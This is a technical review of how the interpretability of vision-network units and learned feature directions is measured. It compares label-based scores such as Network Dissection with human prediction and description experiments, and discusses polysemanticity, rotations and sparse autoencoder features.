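This answer is only partly convincing. The plots show 15 units from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two models in the harder task. A single peak also does not rule out two kinds of behaviour, because the activations for two groups of images can overlap and form one smooth curve.

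*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a unit to which this objection applies. Unit 136 in the last block of a ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but its weaker activations come largely from dogs and similar animals. Someone who had seen only skiers as examples of strong activation would have no reason to expect a dog to activate the unit.

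That would make the task unfair if the score were meant to measure how well participants use the references. But researchers often describe what a unit does after inspecting only the images that activate it most strongly, and the harder task shows how little those images may reveal about the rest of the unit's behaviour. Repeating the experiment with references from the same percentiles as the queries would show how much of the drop comes from the choice of references.

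### A butterfly unit and four bus units

Gale and colleagues examined a unit that looks like a clear object detector when judged only by the images that activate it most strongly. They ran ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. For unit 1199 in layer fc6, 59 of the 60 most strongly activating images showed monarch butterflies, a concept share of 0.98. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had earlier required a share of only 0.75 to call a unit an object detector.

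But the top group contained only 59 of the dataset's 1,241 monarch butterflies, a coverage of about 5%. The others were spread over the unit's whole activation range, and 72 did not activate it at all.

A lower threshold catches more butterflies but also many more images of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, defined as

informedness = coverage + specificity − 1

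where specificity is the fraction of other images that fall below the threshold. The best value for this unit was 0.82, which sounds high. Yet they report that over 99% of the images above that threshold were not monarchs. Their other figures allow at most 98.7%, but the problem is the same. As with the airplane unit in the VGG-16, very few images show the object: monarchs make up only 0.17% of them.

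This unit would probably score well on the standard human task, since most of the images that activate it most strongly show monarchs. But about 36,000 images lie above the 95th percentile of its activations, and at most 1,241 of those can be monarchs. In the harder versions of the task, a participant who had correctly learned to look for monarchs would hardly ever see one among the queries, and would have to choose on some other basis.

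The mismatch extends beyond one unit. Across the roughly 5,200 AlexNet units that Gale and colleagues analysed, the correlation between the share of a unit's top images that showed the concept and the unit's maximum informedness was only 0.15.

Network Dissection cannot score unit 1199, because units in a fully connected layer have no activation map. The bus detectors that Gale and colleagues tested do have an IoU. The test used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. The table gives the units with the highest IoU in each of the three networks, including a tie in VGG-16:

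| Network and training data | IoU for "bus" | Buses among the top 100 images | Mean activation on buses | Mean activation on other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet, Places | 0.17 | 27 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, Places | 0.15 | 45 | 131.9 | 16.1 |
| VGG-16, Places | 0.15 | 53 | 157.6 | 15.2 |

All four units have an IoU well above 0.04, and buses activate them three to ten times as strongly as other images do on average. But none has a concept share close to 0.75. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the best bus detector had no buses among its top 100 images. Another unit in the same layer had 58 buses among its top 100, even though its IoU was only 0.08.

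The bus units have almost the opposite problem from the butterfly unit. At least 99% of the buses activated each bus unit to some extent, but 49% to 91% of the other photographs did too. Buses raise these units' activations but don't reliably produce the highest ones.

Some of the mismatch may come from the change of dataset. Network Dissection measured the overlap in Broden, while Gale and colleagues counted only ImageNet's three bus classes as correct, so a photograph of a tram, or of a street with a bus in the background, would count as an error. The low concept shares show that a high IoU on one dataset is a poor guide to a unit's strongest images on another, but they do not prove that the units' strongest activations are unrelated to buses.

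### How much the weaker activations matter

Ignoring most of the range would be harmless if activations there had little effect on the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on a ResNet-50 by setting one unit's activation to zero at a time and measuring how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For each unit, they added up the sizes of these changes and calculated what share of the total came from the images that activated it most.

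| Images, starting with the strongest | Average share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% (1,000 images) | 10.2% |
| Top 10% (5,000 images) | 31.4% |
| Top 50% (25,000 images) | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2% of activations has about 7.6 times the effect of an average image, but these images are so few that they account for very little of the total. The effect is more concentrated in later layers. The top 10% of images account for 39% of the effect in the last block, compared with 12% in the first convolutional layer, where it is spread almost evenly.

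These figures probably overstate how much the weaker activations contribute to the network's decisions. Because Oikarinen and Weng added up absolute changes in loss, many tiny increases and decreases can make a large total even if they would otherwise cancel out. The experiment shows that weaker activations affect the output, but not that they carry information a person could put into words.

### Explaining each range separately

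La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, tried to label the whole range of activations. Their method extends Compositional Explanations, which Mu and Andreas developed from Network Dissection. Compositional Explanations describes a unit with a logical formula such as "cat OR dog" instead of a single label, but still uses only the top 0.5% of activations.

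Lowering the threshold alone changes which labels units receive. When La Rosa and colleagues lowered it in steps from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50% for 100 units, colours became more common in the formulas and objects less common. The ceiling on IoU would produce this pattern, because common concepts can score higher when the active area is larger.

La Rosa and colleagues argue that size does not explain the result, because colours and objects have similar average areas but changed in opposite directions. They conclude that units recognise different concepts at different activation levels. But if they measured area only within the images that show a concept, their argument does not account for how often each concept appears. In Broden, the average colour appears in about 120 times as many images as the average object.

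A lower threshold also mixes strong and weak activations together. Clustered Compositional Explanations keeps them apart:

1. Run the labelled images through the network and collect all of the unit's nonzero activations.
2. Divide these values into five groups with K-means, an algorithm that puts each value in the group with the nearest average. The lowest and highest values in a group become the limits of one activation range.
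3. For each range, mark the pixels where the unit's activation falls between the two limits.
4. Compare the marked area with every single label and keep the labels with the highest IoU.
5. Extend each of these with a second label, using AND, OR or AND NOT, and keep the best formulas. Then do the same with a third label.
6. Report the formula with the highest IoU for each range.

The IoU calculation is the same as in Network Dissection, except that it uses the pixels that satisfy the formula instead of the labelled area. The score is the same as in Compositional Explanations when there is a single range that starts at the usual threshold and has no upper limit.

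Checking every candidate formula for five ranges would take too long, so the program first calculates an upper limit on each formula's IoU from the sizes and positions of the labelled areas. It then skips formulas that cannot have the highest IoU. In a test on the usual top 0.5% of activations, this reduced the formulas checked per unit from about 40,000 to 129, and the time from over an hour to less than two minutes.

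La Rosa and colleagues applied the method mainly to the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places. They also examined a DenseNet-161 layer without a ReLU, where activations can be negative. In both networks, the method assigned many ranges what they call unspecialized formulas, such as "black OR blue OR grey". The same few formulas came up for many different units, and in untrained networks they appeared in every range. The search seems to return them when there is no specific pattern to find.

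| Range | Average IoU, ResNet-18 | Unspecialized, ResNet-18 | Unspecialized, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 5% |

The uninformative activations are close to zero in both networks, which puts them at the bottom of the range in the ResNet-18 and in the middle in the DenseNet-161. Strongly negative activations usually receive a specific formula, which supports the idea that the weak references in the human task can share a pattern of their own.

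The lowest range of the ResNet-18 has the highest average IoU even though its formulas are almost uninformative. Size alone can produce such a score. If a range covers a third of the pixels and an unrelated formula covers half of them, the two will overlap by chance on a sixth of the pixels. Their union covers two thirds, so the IoU is 0.25. IoU therefore cannot show which part of a unit's range is easiest to interpret unless the comparison accounts for the size of the areas.

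La Rosa and colleagues found that, above the values near zero, formulas tend to become more specific as activation rises. Lower ranges match general concepts such as "building" or "sky", and higher ones match particular objects. For example, unit 455 responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Weaker activations often occur around the object that produces the strongest ones. In such cases, the strongest activations are at least a reasonable guide to the weaker ones. In other units, the ranges match unrelated concepts. Unit 368, for example, matches windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels.

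### Whether the network uses the lower ranges

La Rosa and colleagues then masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed.

| Masked activations | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Range 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 12.9% |

They conclude that the whole range of activations affects the network's decisions. Masking the lowest range has the least effect, but it still changes nearly one prediction in ten, even though that range's formulas are almost always unspecialized. An activation can therefore influence the output without matching any concept on the list.

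The ranges contain different numbers of activations, so the percentages do not show that all ranges are equally important. Masking many small values could change as many predictions as masking a few large ones. Masking the top 0.5% has about the same effect as masking whole ranges further down, which suggests that each of the top activations matters much more. Oikarinen and Weng found the same pattern when they compared images.

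Fuller descriptions have given disappointing results in predicting a unit's activations, though the added detail should help. Oikarinen and colleagues included longer descriptions when they automatically compared labels for ResNet-50 units, using an image-and-text model to score how far each concept was present in an image.

| Description | Concepts per unit | Average correlation with the activations |
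|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 1 | 0.12 |
| Compositional Explanations | 3 | 0.14 |
| Clustered Compositional Explanations | 5 | 0.10 |
| Clustered Compositional Explanations | 15 | 0.15 |
| Linear Explanations, from ImageNet labels | 4.4 on average | 0.29 |

Five formulas with 15 concepts predict the activations only slightly better than one formula with three. Linear Explanations, the method of Oikarinen and Weng, predicts them much better with fewer concepts. It describes a unit as a weighted sum, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + ..., and chooses the weights to fit the activations on all images. Splitting the range into five parts is therefore not enough for a description to predict activations well.

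The methods use different labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The first four descriptions rely on Broden, which suits these units poorly, while this version of Linear Explanations uses ImageNet's own classes and broader categories. But Linear Explanations also came first when people judged the concepts and each method could use only one per unit. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only one of the five methods in that test to fit the whole activation range.

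Oikarinen and Weng also replaced a unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss on each image. On their scale, perfect predictions score 1 and always predicting the unit's average scores 0. Network Dissection's labels scored 0.017, and the best version of Linear Explanations, which can draw on thousands of additional concepts, scored 0.073. So even a description fitted to the whole range leaves out most of what the network uses the unit for.

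## Units that respond to several different things

A single label is also inadequate when a unit responds to unrelated things. For example, InceptionV1's unit 55 responds to both cats and cars. Such a unit can score well on both measures, though for different reasons.

### One unit under both measures

Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels, half of them on cats and half on cars, and cats cover 20,000 pixels of the dataset. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 2,500 = 22,500 pixels, so the IoU for "cat" is 2,500/22,500, or 0.11. If cars cover 30,000 pixels, the IoU for "car" is 2,500/32,500, or 0.08. Both exceed the 0.04 threshold, but only the best label counts, so the unit is recorded as a cat detector and its response to cars is not recorded. The layer's detector count includes cars only if "car" is the best label of some other unit.

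The unit's activation on cars hardly affects its score for cats. If the unit were active on the same cat pixels and nothing else, its IoU for cats would be 2,500/20,000, or 0.125. If the other 2,500 active pixels were scattered over dozens of unrelated objects, the IoU would still be 0.11.

In the human task, the strong references for unit 55 would almost always include both cats and cars. With nine independent draws, all nine would show the same thing in only one trial in 256. A participant who has seen both can accept either one in a query, so they could predict the unit's response correctly in nearly every trial.

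A rarer trigger is easier to miss. If cars make up only 10% of the strongly activating images, nine references will include no car with probability 0.9⁹, or 0.39. A participant who then gets a car as the strong query has to guess. But only one strong query in ten shows a car, so this happens in about 4% of trials, and half of the guesses will be right. Expected accuracy is still 98%. If the rarer trigger makes up a fraction f of the strong images, the loss of accuracy is roughly

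½ · f · (1 − f)⁹

which is largest at f = 0.1. With nine references, a second trigger therefore never costs more than about two percentage points.

The same calculation works for more triggers. The table is based on three assumptions: the triggers are equally common, each covers 20,000 pixels, and a participant recognises any trigger that appears in at least one reference.

| Number of triggers | Highest IoU | Expected human accuracy |
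|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.042 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.020 | 81% |
| 20 | 0.010 | 68% |

A unit with five unrelated triggers would still qualify as a detector. A unit with ten would not, but its expected accuracy would be about average for the real units in the 2023 human study. Real participants might do worse, since they could overlook a trigger that appears in only one of nine cluttered photographs. They might also do better if they used the weak references to eliminate the wrong query.

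The automated versions of the task differ in how they handle mixed references. The MIS averages a query's similarity over all nine references, so references that show cars lower the score of a cat image. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* uses only the most similar reference, which is closer to how a participant who accepts either trigger would judge.

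### Units and random directions

If many units mix unrelated things, a unit may be the wrong object to score. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared units with random directions in activation space by looking at the images that activated each most strongly. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for a unit shared some property, such as a diagonal straight stroke, but the top images for a random direction shared properties that seemed just as meaningful. The paper concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting a network.

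Bau and colleagues designed their rotation experiment to test this claim. If interpretable concepts lie along most directions, rotating a layer should change which concepts its units match but not how many. If training aligns concepts with individual units, rotation should reduce the number of concepts matched. In AlexNet, that number fell by 80%, even though the network's output stayed the same.

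They also tried partial rotations Q^α, where α = 0 leaves the units as they are and α = 1 is the full rotation. The count fell as α increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, and found a significant drop in both.

Units therefore match labelled concepts much more often than random directions do. This does not quite refute the 2013 observation, because the top images for a random direction can share a visible property without overlapping any label in Broden. The experiment also compares units only with random directions, so carefully chosen directions might still do better than units.

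### The role of the activation function

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains why units might be special. Applying an activation function to each unit separately makes the unit axes different from all other directions, which gives training a reason to align features with them. Such axes form a privileged basis. If the activation function is ReLU, z is a vector of activations and A is an invertible matrix, then

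ReLU(Az) = A · ReLU(z)

holds for every z only if A does no more than reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. Most rotations mix the units, so they don't satisfy this. Without an activation function, the next layer can absorb any rotation into its weights, and no set of axes has an advantage.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) tested this explanation by repeating the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units. In a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each residual block, rotation made no difference. In a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point, the number of interpretable units rose. Before rotation, these last two networks had far fewer units that matched concepts than the ordinary ResNet-50.

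A low detector count in such a layer may therefore be weak evidence of which concepts the layer represents. The concepts could lie along directions that don't align with individual units, in which case Network Dissection would not find them.

Other work supports the link to the activation function. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes networks with new activation functions that favour directions other than the unit axes. After training, the activations clustered around those directions. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) examines whether later layers can learn to undo a random rotation of an earlier one. It concludes that the basis matters, but that networks don't need any single basis to reach the same accuracy. Training seems to favour the unit axes when there is an activation function, but the task doesn't require them.

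### Searching for better directions

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, replaced the random rotation with a learned one. They reasoned that if each direction stands for one concept, any position in an image should strongly activate only a few directions, because a patch that shows a car does not also show a plane or the sky. Their program starts from the unit axes and rotates the basis until this holds for most positions. It uses no concept labels until the end, when Network Dissection labels the resulting directions.

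To avoid choosing an IoU cut-off, Doumanoglou and colleagues counted the detectors at every cut-off from 0 to 1 and took the area under the curve, which equals the sum of the IoUs of all the directions. A second score counts each concept only once, using its best direction. In the last layers of four networks, the learned directions had a higher total IoU than the units. The second score improved less consistently. It rose clearly for a ResNet-18 trained on places but stayed about the same for a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

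Each learned direction also had its own learned activation threshold, while the units kept the threshold at the top 0.5% of activations, so some of the improvement may come from thresholds that suit common concepts better. Still, the results suggest that the unit axes are better than random ones but not the best available.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* reaches a similar conclusion using image similarity instead of labels. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues gave each direction an interpretability index, the average similarity between pairs of the five images that activate it most. Unlike accuracy on the forced-choice task, this index falls when the top images show two unrelated things. They preferred the index partly because the automated accuracy was often close to its maximum, which made it hard to tell directions apart.

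Klindt and colleagues looked for directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The best method was K-means, which groups similar activation vectors and uses the centre of each group as a direction. Its directions had a higher average index than the layer's 256 units and than directions from a sparse autoencoder and several standard decomposition methods. The improvement appeared even when they used only the more interpretable half of the units. The K-means directions were also easier to predict in the automated forced-choice task, at every difficulty level. This advantage was largest when the program compared images by colour and smallest when it compared them by category.

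No people judged these directions. The similarity measure had agreed only moderately with human choices, and K-means may have a built-in advantage because it groups images that the network already represents as similar. In an early layer, such images may simply have similar colours.

### Comparing units with dictionary features in people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested learned directions in three online experiments with 481 participants, 392 of whom passed the checks. Each participant saw either units or dictionary features, which are directions from a method that rebuilds a layer's activations from a small set of components.

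They used non-negative matrix factorization instead of a sparse autoencoder. It approximates a matrix A of activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, as

A ≈ ZDᵀ

where no entry of Z or D is negative. The columns of D are the directions, and Z gives the amount of each direction in each input. For each of 80 units per network, Colin and colleagues selected a matching feature:

1. Take the 300 images that activate the unit most.
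2. Learn ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest across the 300 images.
4. Rank 2,900 images by this direction. These are the 2,500 that activate the original unit most and the 400 that activate it least.

Participants then did the usual forced-choice task. In the first experiment, the weak references could come from quite different categories from the strong ones, so a participant might choose correctly just by noticing that the pattern had nothing to do with monkeys. The other two experiments matched the weak references to the strong ones by category. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

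| Network | Weak references | Accuracy for units | Accuracy for dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Not matched | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Matched by category | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| VGG-16 | Matched by category | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% |

Dictionary features were easier to predict in all three experiments. For ResNet-50, matching the categories widened the gap from about five points to nine, so ruling out answers by category does not seem to explain the advantage. However, Colin and colleagues inspected the matched trials and thought the matching had only partly worked.

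The features also affected the networks' outputs. Colin and colleagues estimated how sensitive the output was to each unit and each feature. They found no significant difference between units and features in ResNet-50, and slightly greater sensitivity to features in VGG-16.

Like Network Dissection, the method covers only one of the things a unit responds to. For a unit that responds to cats and cars, the ten directions might include one for cats and another for cars, but participants would see only the more common of the two. The experiments therefore show that people can predict a unit's main component better than the whole unit, but they don't show that people would understand the other nine directions, or a dictionary learned from a whole layer's activations on ordinary images.

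In the calculation above, a second trigger alone caused a loss of at most two points, and the gap here is larger. Perhaps many units have more than two triggers, or people find it hard to learn several patterns from nine mixed images.

### How tests on units can hide differences between models

In both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, people predicted dictionary features more accurately in deeper layers. The correlation between accuracy and depth was 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG-16. For units, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Someone who tested only units could conclude that depth makes little difference, even though deeper layers may contain clear patterns that no single unit isolates.

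The same problem affects comparisons between networks. In the matched experiments, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had nearly the same accuracy with units, but ResNet-50 was 3.6 points ahead with dictionary features. VGG-16 had been slightly ahead on the MIS, which scores units, at 89.3% against 87.4%.

Colin and colleagues explain this by how closely each network's features follow its unit axes. For a direction d in a layer with p units, they computed

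(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of d's entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. The result is 1 if the direction lies along a single unit and 0 if it is spread evenly over all of them. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. ResNet-50's features are spread over more units, so testing its units one at a time probably underestimates how interpretable its representation is.

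They take the lower value as a sign of more superposition, but it shows only that the directions are more spread out. The evidence for ResNet-50's lead is also modest. The p-value of 0.016 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. With only two networks, it is hard to know how often switching from units to features would change a ranking.

Even so, the new order matches the detector counts, where a ResNet also ranks above VGG-16. Some of the conflict between the two rankings may therefore come from scoring units instead of directions. But the detector counts came from the units of a different ResNet, and nobody has compared all the models in the MIS ranking by their dictionary features.

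*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly reports that AlexNet's units are less interpretable than the principal components of its activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. The units also explain less of what the network does.

### Measuring polysemanticity directly

Neither original measure reports whether a unit has several triggers. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, propose a score for this. Their program takes the images that activate a unit most and crops each to the relevant part. Another vision network, such as DINOv2 or CLIP, turns each crop into a vector, so that crops with similar content have similar vectors. A clustering algorithm divides the vectors into two groups, and the program adds up the vectors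 in each group to get s₁ and s₂. The score is

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(s₁, s₂)

where cos is the cosine similarity. For the cat-and-car unit, one group would probably contain the cats and the other the cars. If their cosine similarity were 0.3, the score would be 0.7. For a unit that responds only to cats, both groups would show cats and the score would be close to zero.

Dreyer and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. Participants looked at the 20 image patches that activated a unit most and said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. One theme counted as 0, several as 1, and no common theme as 0.5. The scores had a correlation above 0.74 with these answers. They also matched the answers better than clarity, the average similarity between all pairs of a unit's top images.

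Each participant also judged control sets, which came either from one clear unit or from a mixture of two. The researchers discarded 23 of the 108 completed questionnaires, all from people who did poorly on the controls. But they chose the clear units for the controls by computed clarity, so the filter may have favoured people whose judgements agreed with the similarity model.

Like the other measures, the score can miss rare triggers. If cars made up 10% of the images that strongly activate a unit, a sample of 20 would contain two cars on average and none about 12% of the time. Even when one or two cars appear, the clustering algorithm may group them with cats. The score also misses triggers that activate the unit only moderately.

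Dreyer and colleagues used the score to compare networks. They found more polysemantic units in the narrow ResNet-18, and found that units in vision transformers were less clear than those in ResNets. They suggest that transformers do worse because many of them don't use ReLU, which would fit the results of the rotation experiments. Penalising large activations during training made units less polysemantic in almost all the networks they tested.

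### Polysemantic features in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoder features can also be polysemantic, even though they are meant to separate the triggers that units mix together. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, studied this in language models, where the usual tests can also miss a rare trigger. Their example is a feature that responds to about one word in 10,000, when the text mentions Socrates or Los Angeles. If a language model's explanation mentions only Socrates and the test uses random text, that text will probably contain neither trigger, so the incomplete explanation will seem perfect.

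In their own test, Zhang and Wang used examples from the whole activation range. They gave a language model the explanation and three new pieces of text, one each with low, medium and high activation, and asked it to order the texts by activation. Guessing would succeed one time in six. They also grouped features by dominance, the average share of the total activation that a feature contributes.

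They evaluated more than 600 autoencoders. The most dominant quarter of features had an average accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. These dominant features were less accurate than the rest in about 65% of the autoencoders. The gap was significant for five of the seven types of autoencoder.

A gap of 2.3 points is small, and a low score doesn't prove that a feature is polysemantic, because the feature might respond to one thing that is hard to put into words. Better evidence comes from 210 autoencoders trained on synthetic data, where the researchers knew the true concepts. In these autoencoders too, the most dominant features were less likely to respond to only one concept.

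Dominant features were also more likely to duplicate one another. In a small language model, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose", but the directions they added to the model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Zhang and Wang artificially added each direction and found very similar effects on the model's output. The two features would look unrelated if judged only by a list of the texts that activate each one.

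## Features that people recognise but no dataset labels

A unit can respond to a feature that anyone can recognise and still not be counted as a detector if the dataset has no label for that feature. Bau and colleagues acknowledged this limit and planned to add more kinds of concept to Broden. The missing labels would not affect a comparison of models if they excluded the same share of each model's recognisable units.

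Suppose people can recognise what all 100 units in each of two layers respond to. In the first layer, 60 units each respond to a different concept on the list. In the second, only 30 do. The first layer therefore has twice the detector count, although people understand both layers equally well. The forced-choice task uses no list, so the two layers could get the same score.

### What a fixed list misses

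Network Dissection's labels differed from people's descriptions for two units in the fourth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on places. People described one as "windows", but its label was the texture "chequered". They described the other as "horizontal lines", but its label was "crosswalk".

The second unit probably shows the effect of a missing label. Each Broden concept corresponds to one English word, so "horizontal lines" was not available, and the program assigned "crosswalk", an object that contains such lines. If the human description is right, the unit should also respond to window blinds, which someone relying on "crosswalk" would not expect. The first unit is different, because windows are the kind of object that Broden labels. But the program scores textures and objects on different photographs, and "chequered" had the higher score on its set.

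Both units received a label, so a missing concept does not always lower the count and can instead cause a unit to be counted under the wrong name. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, give an extreme example. They used labelled photographs of everyday scenes to test a network trained to recognise bird species. One of the best matches was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, although pool tables had no part in the network's training.

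People describe many features that would be hard to list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, showed people the image regions that most activated a unit and asked what the regions had in common. They collected three descriptions for each of about 20,000 units in seven models, then trained a program called MILAN to describe new units. Its descriptions include "splashes of water" and "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

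The share of recognisable units that a list of labels misses varies between layers. Raters in Bau and colleagues' test rejected automatic labels far more often in AlexNet's first layer than in its last convolutional layer. Hernandez and colleagues found that units described with many adjectives are most common in early layers, while units described with many prepositions, which usually express spatial relations, are most common in middle layers. Removing either kind from a ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy faster than removing random units.

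The share may also depend on how a network was trained. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes features in DINO, a self-supervised vision model, that help with judging depth. They respond to converging lines, soft shadows, and transitions between areas with more and less texture. Lists of objects and parts tend to leave out such features. If self-supervised networks have more of them, testing with Broden would miss more interpretable units in these networks than in supervised ones. So the low number of object detectors in self-supervised networks does not show that people would find their units harder to understand.

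### Matching, naming and predicting

Someone who recognises a feature may be able to match it to a label on a list, name it in their own words, or predict where it will be active in a new image. A person can have one of these abilities without another. For example, they might know exactly where to look for a certain kind of curved edge but have no good phrase for it.

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, made a similar distinction for groups of images that a network forms. A group is learnable if people who have seen a few examples can tell which new images belong to it. It is describable if a short text can replace the examples. They noted that the groups often don't match a label in any dataset but still seem intuitively interpretable.

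Network Dissection tests only whether a unit matches a concept on a list, and the forced-choice task tests only whether people can predict the unit's activations. The forced-choice task requires neither a list of concepts nor a verbal description, so if the two measures rank models differently, either difference could be responsible. An experiment that asks people to describe units in their own words and to predict the units' activations, using the same models, can help separate the two explanations.

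### The clicking and description tasks

Colin and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2026 on six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on large datasets for use in many tasks. Of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. Participants gave more than 15,000 responses, and the researchers analysed about 13,400 of them, from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

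The researchers tested sparse autoencoder features from each model's final representation. To find comparable features, they took one image from each of 559 broad classes that together cover ImageNet, then selected the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of each image. This gave 1,677 trials per model but only 545 to 1,305 different features, because some features were in the top three for several images. In a pilot, testing more features gave a steadier average for a model than testing each feature more often.

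In both tasks, participants saw one synthetic image and nine photographs, all of which strongly activated the feature. Each photograph came with a heatmap showing where the feature was active.

In the clicking task, participants then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. There was no second image to rule out, so they could not answer by elimination as in the older forced-choice task. The score depends on the heatmap value v at the clicked point. Let p be the fraction of pixels with a value no higher than v, and let p_μ be the same fraction for the heatmap's mean value. The score s is

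s = 0.5 · p/p_μ, if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ), otherwise

A click on the pixel with the strongest activation scores 1, and a click on a pixel with average activation scores 0.5. Suppose 80% of the pixels are below the mean, as when activation is concentrated in a small area. A click on a pixel that exceeds 90% of the others then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10/0.20 = 0.75. If only half of the pixels are below the mean, the same percentile scores 0.90. A click must therefore be more precise to get the same score when the active area is small.

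Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks score 0.5 on average only if half of the pixels are below the mean. Their average score is 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which is 0.35 in the first example. Random clicking therefore scores worse on concentrated features than on spread-out ones.

In the description task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used about 300 features per model, chosen evenly across the range of clicking scores, with about three descriptions for each. They computed two scores:

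- **Plausibility** measures whether a description fits the images. A CLIP model converts the description into a vector, and does the same for a crop around the most active point in each of the nine photographs. The score is the average cosine similarity between the text and the crops. Descriptions paired with images of other features average 0.19.
- **Agreement** measures whether different people describe the feature in similar ways. A language model converts each description into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of descriptions.

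A description can do well on one score and badly on the other. For example, several people might agree on a description of the main object in the photographs even though the feature responds to something in the background.

### Results for the six models

The table gives the median clicking, plausibility and agreement scores for each model, with clicking scores multiplied by 100, and the average confidence.

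| Model | Training | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

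The supervised ViT-B scored higher on all three measures of interpretability than all four foundation models, which are about the same size. ViT-S, a smaller supervised model, also scored higher than all four, but was barely ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 on the clicking task. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a shorter conference paper, reports the same advantage for supervised models on the clicking task.

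The size of ViT-B's lead depends on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a second heatmap method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The plausibility results were more stable. With each of seven image-and-text models as the scorer, the supervised ViT-B came first among the five models of its size and SigLIP came last.

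Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest clicking and agreement scores and the second-lowest plausibility. The differences in confidence were small, but a study that only asked people how well they understood the features would have ranked DINOv2 first. Across the models, confidence correlated at only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement.

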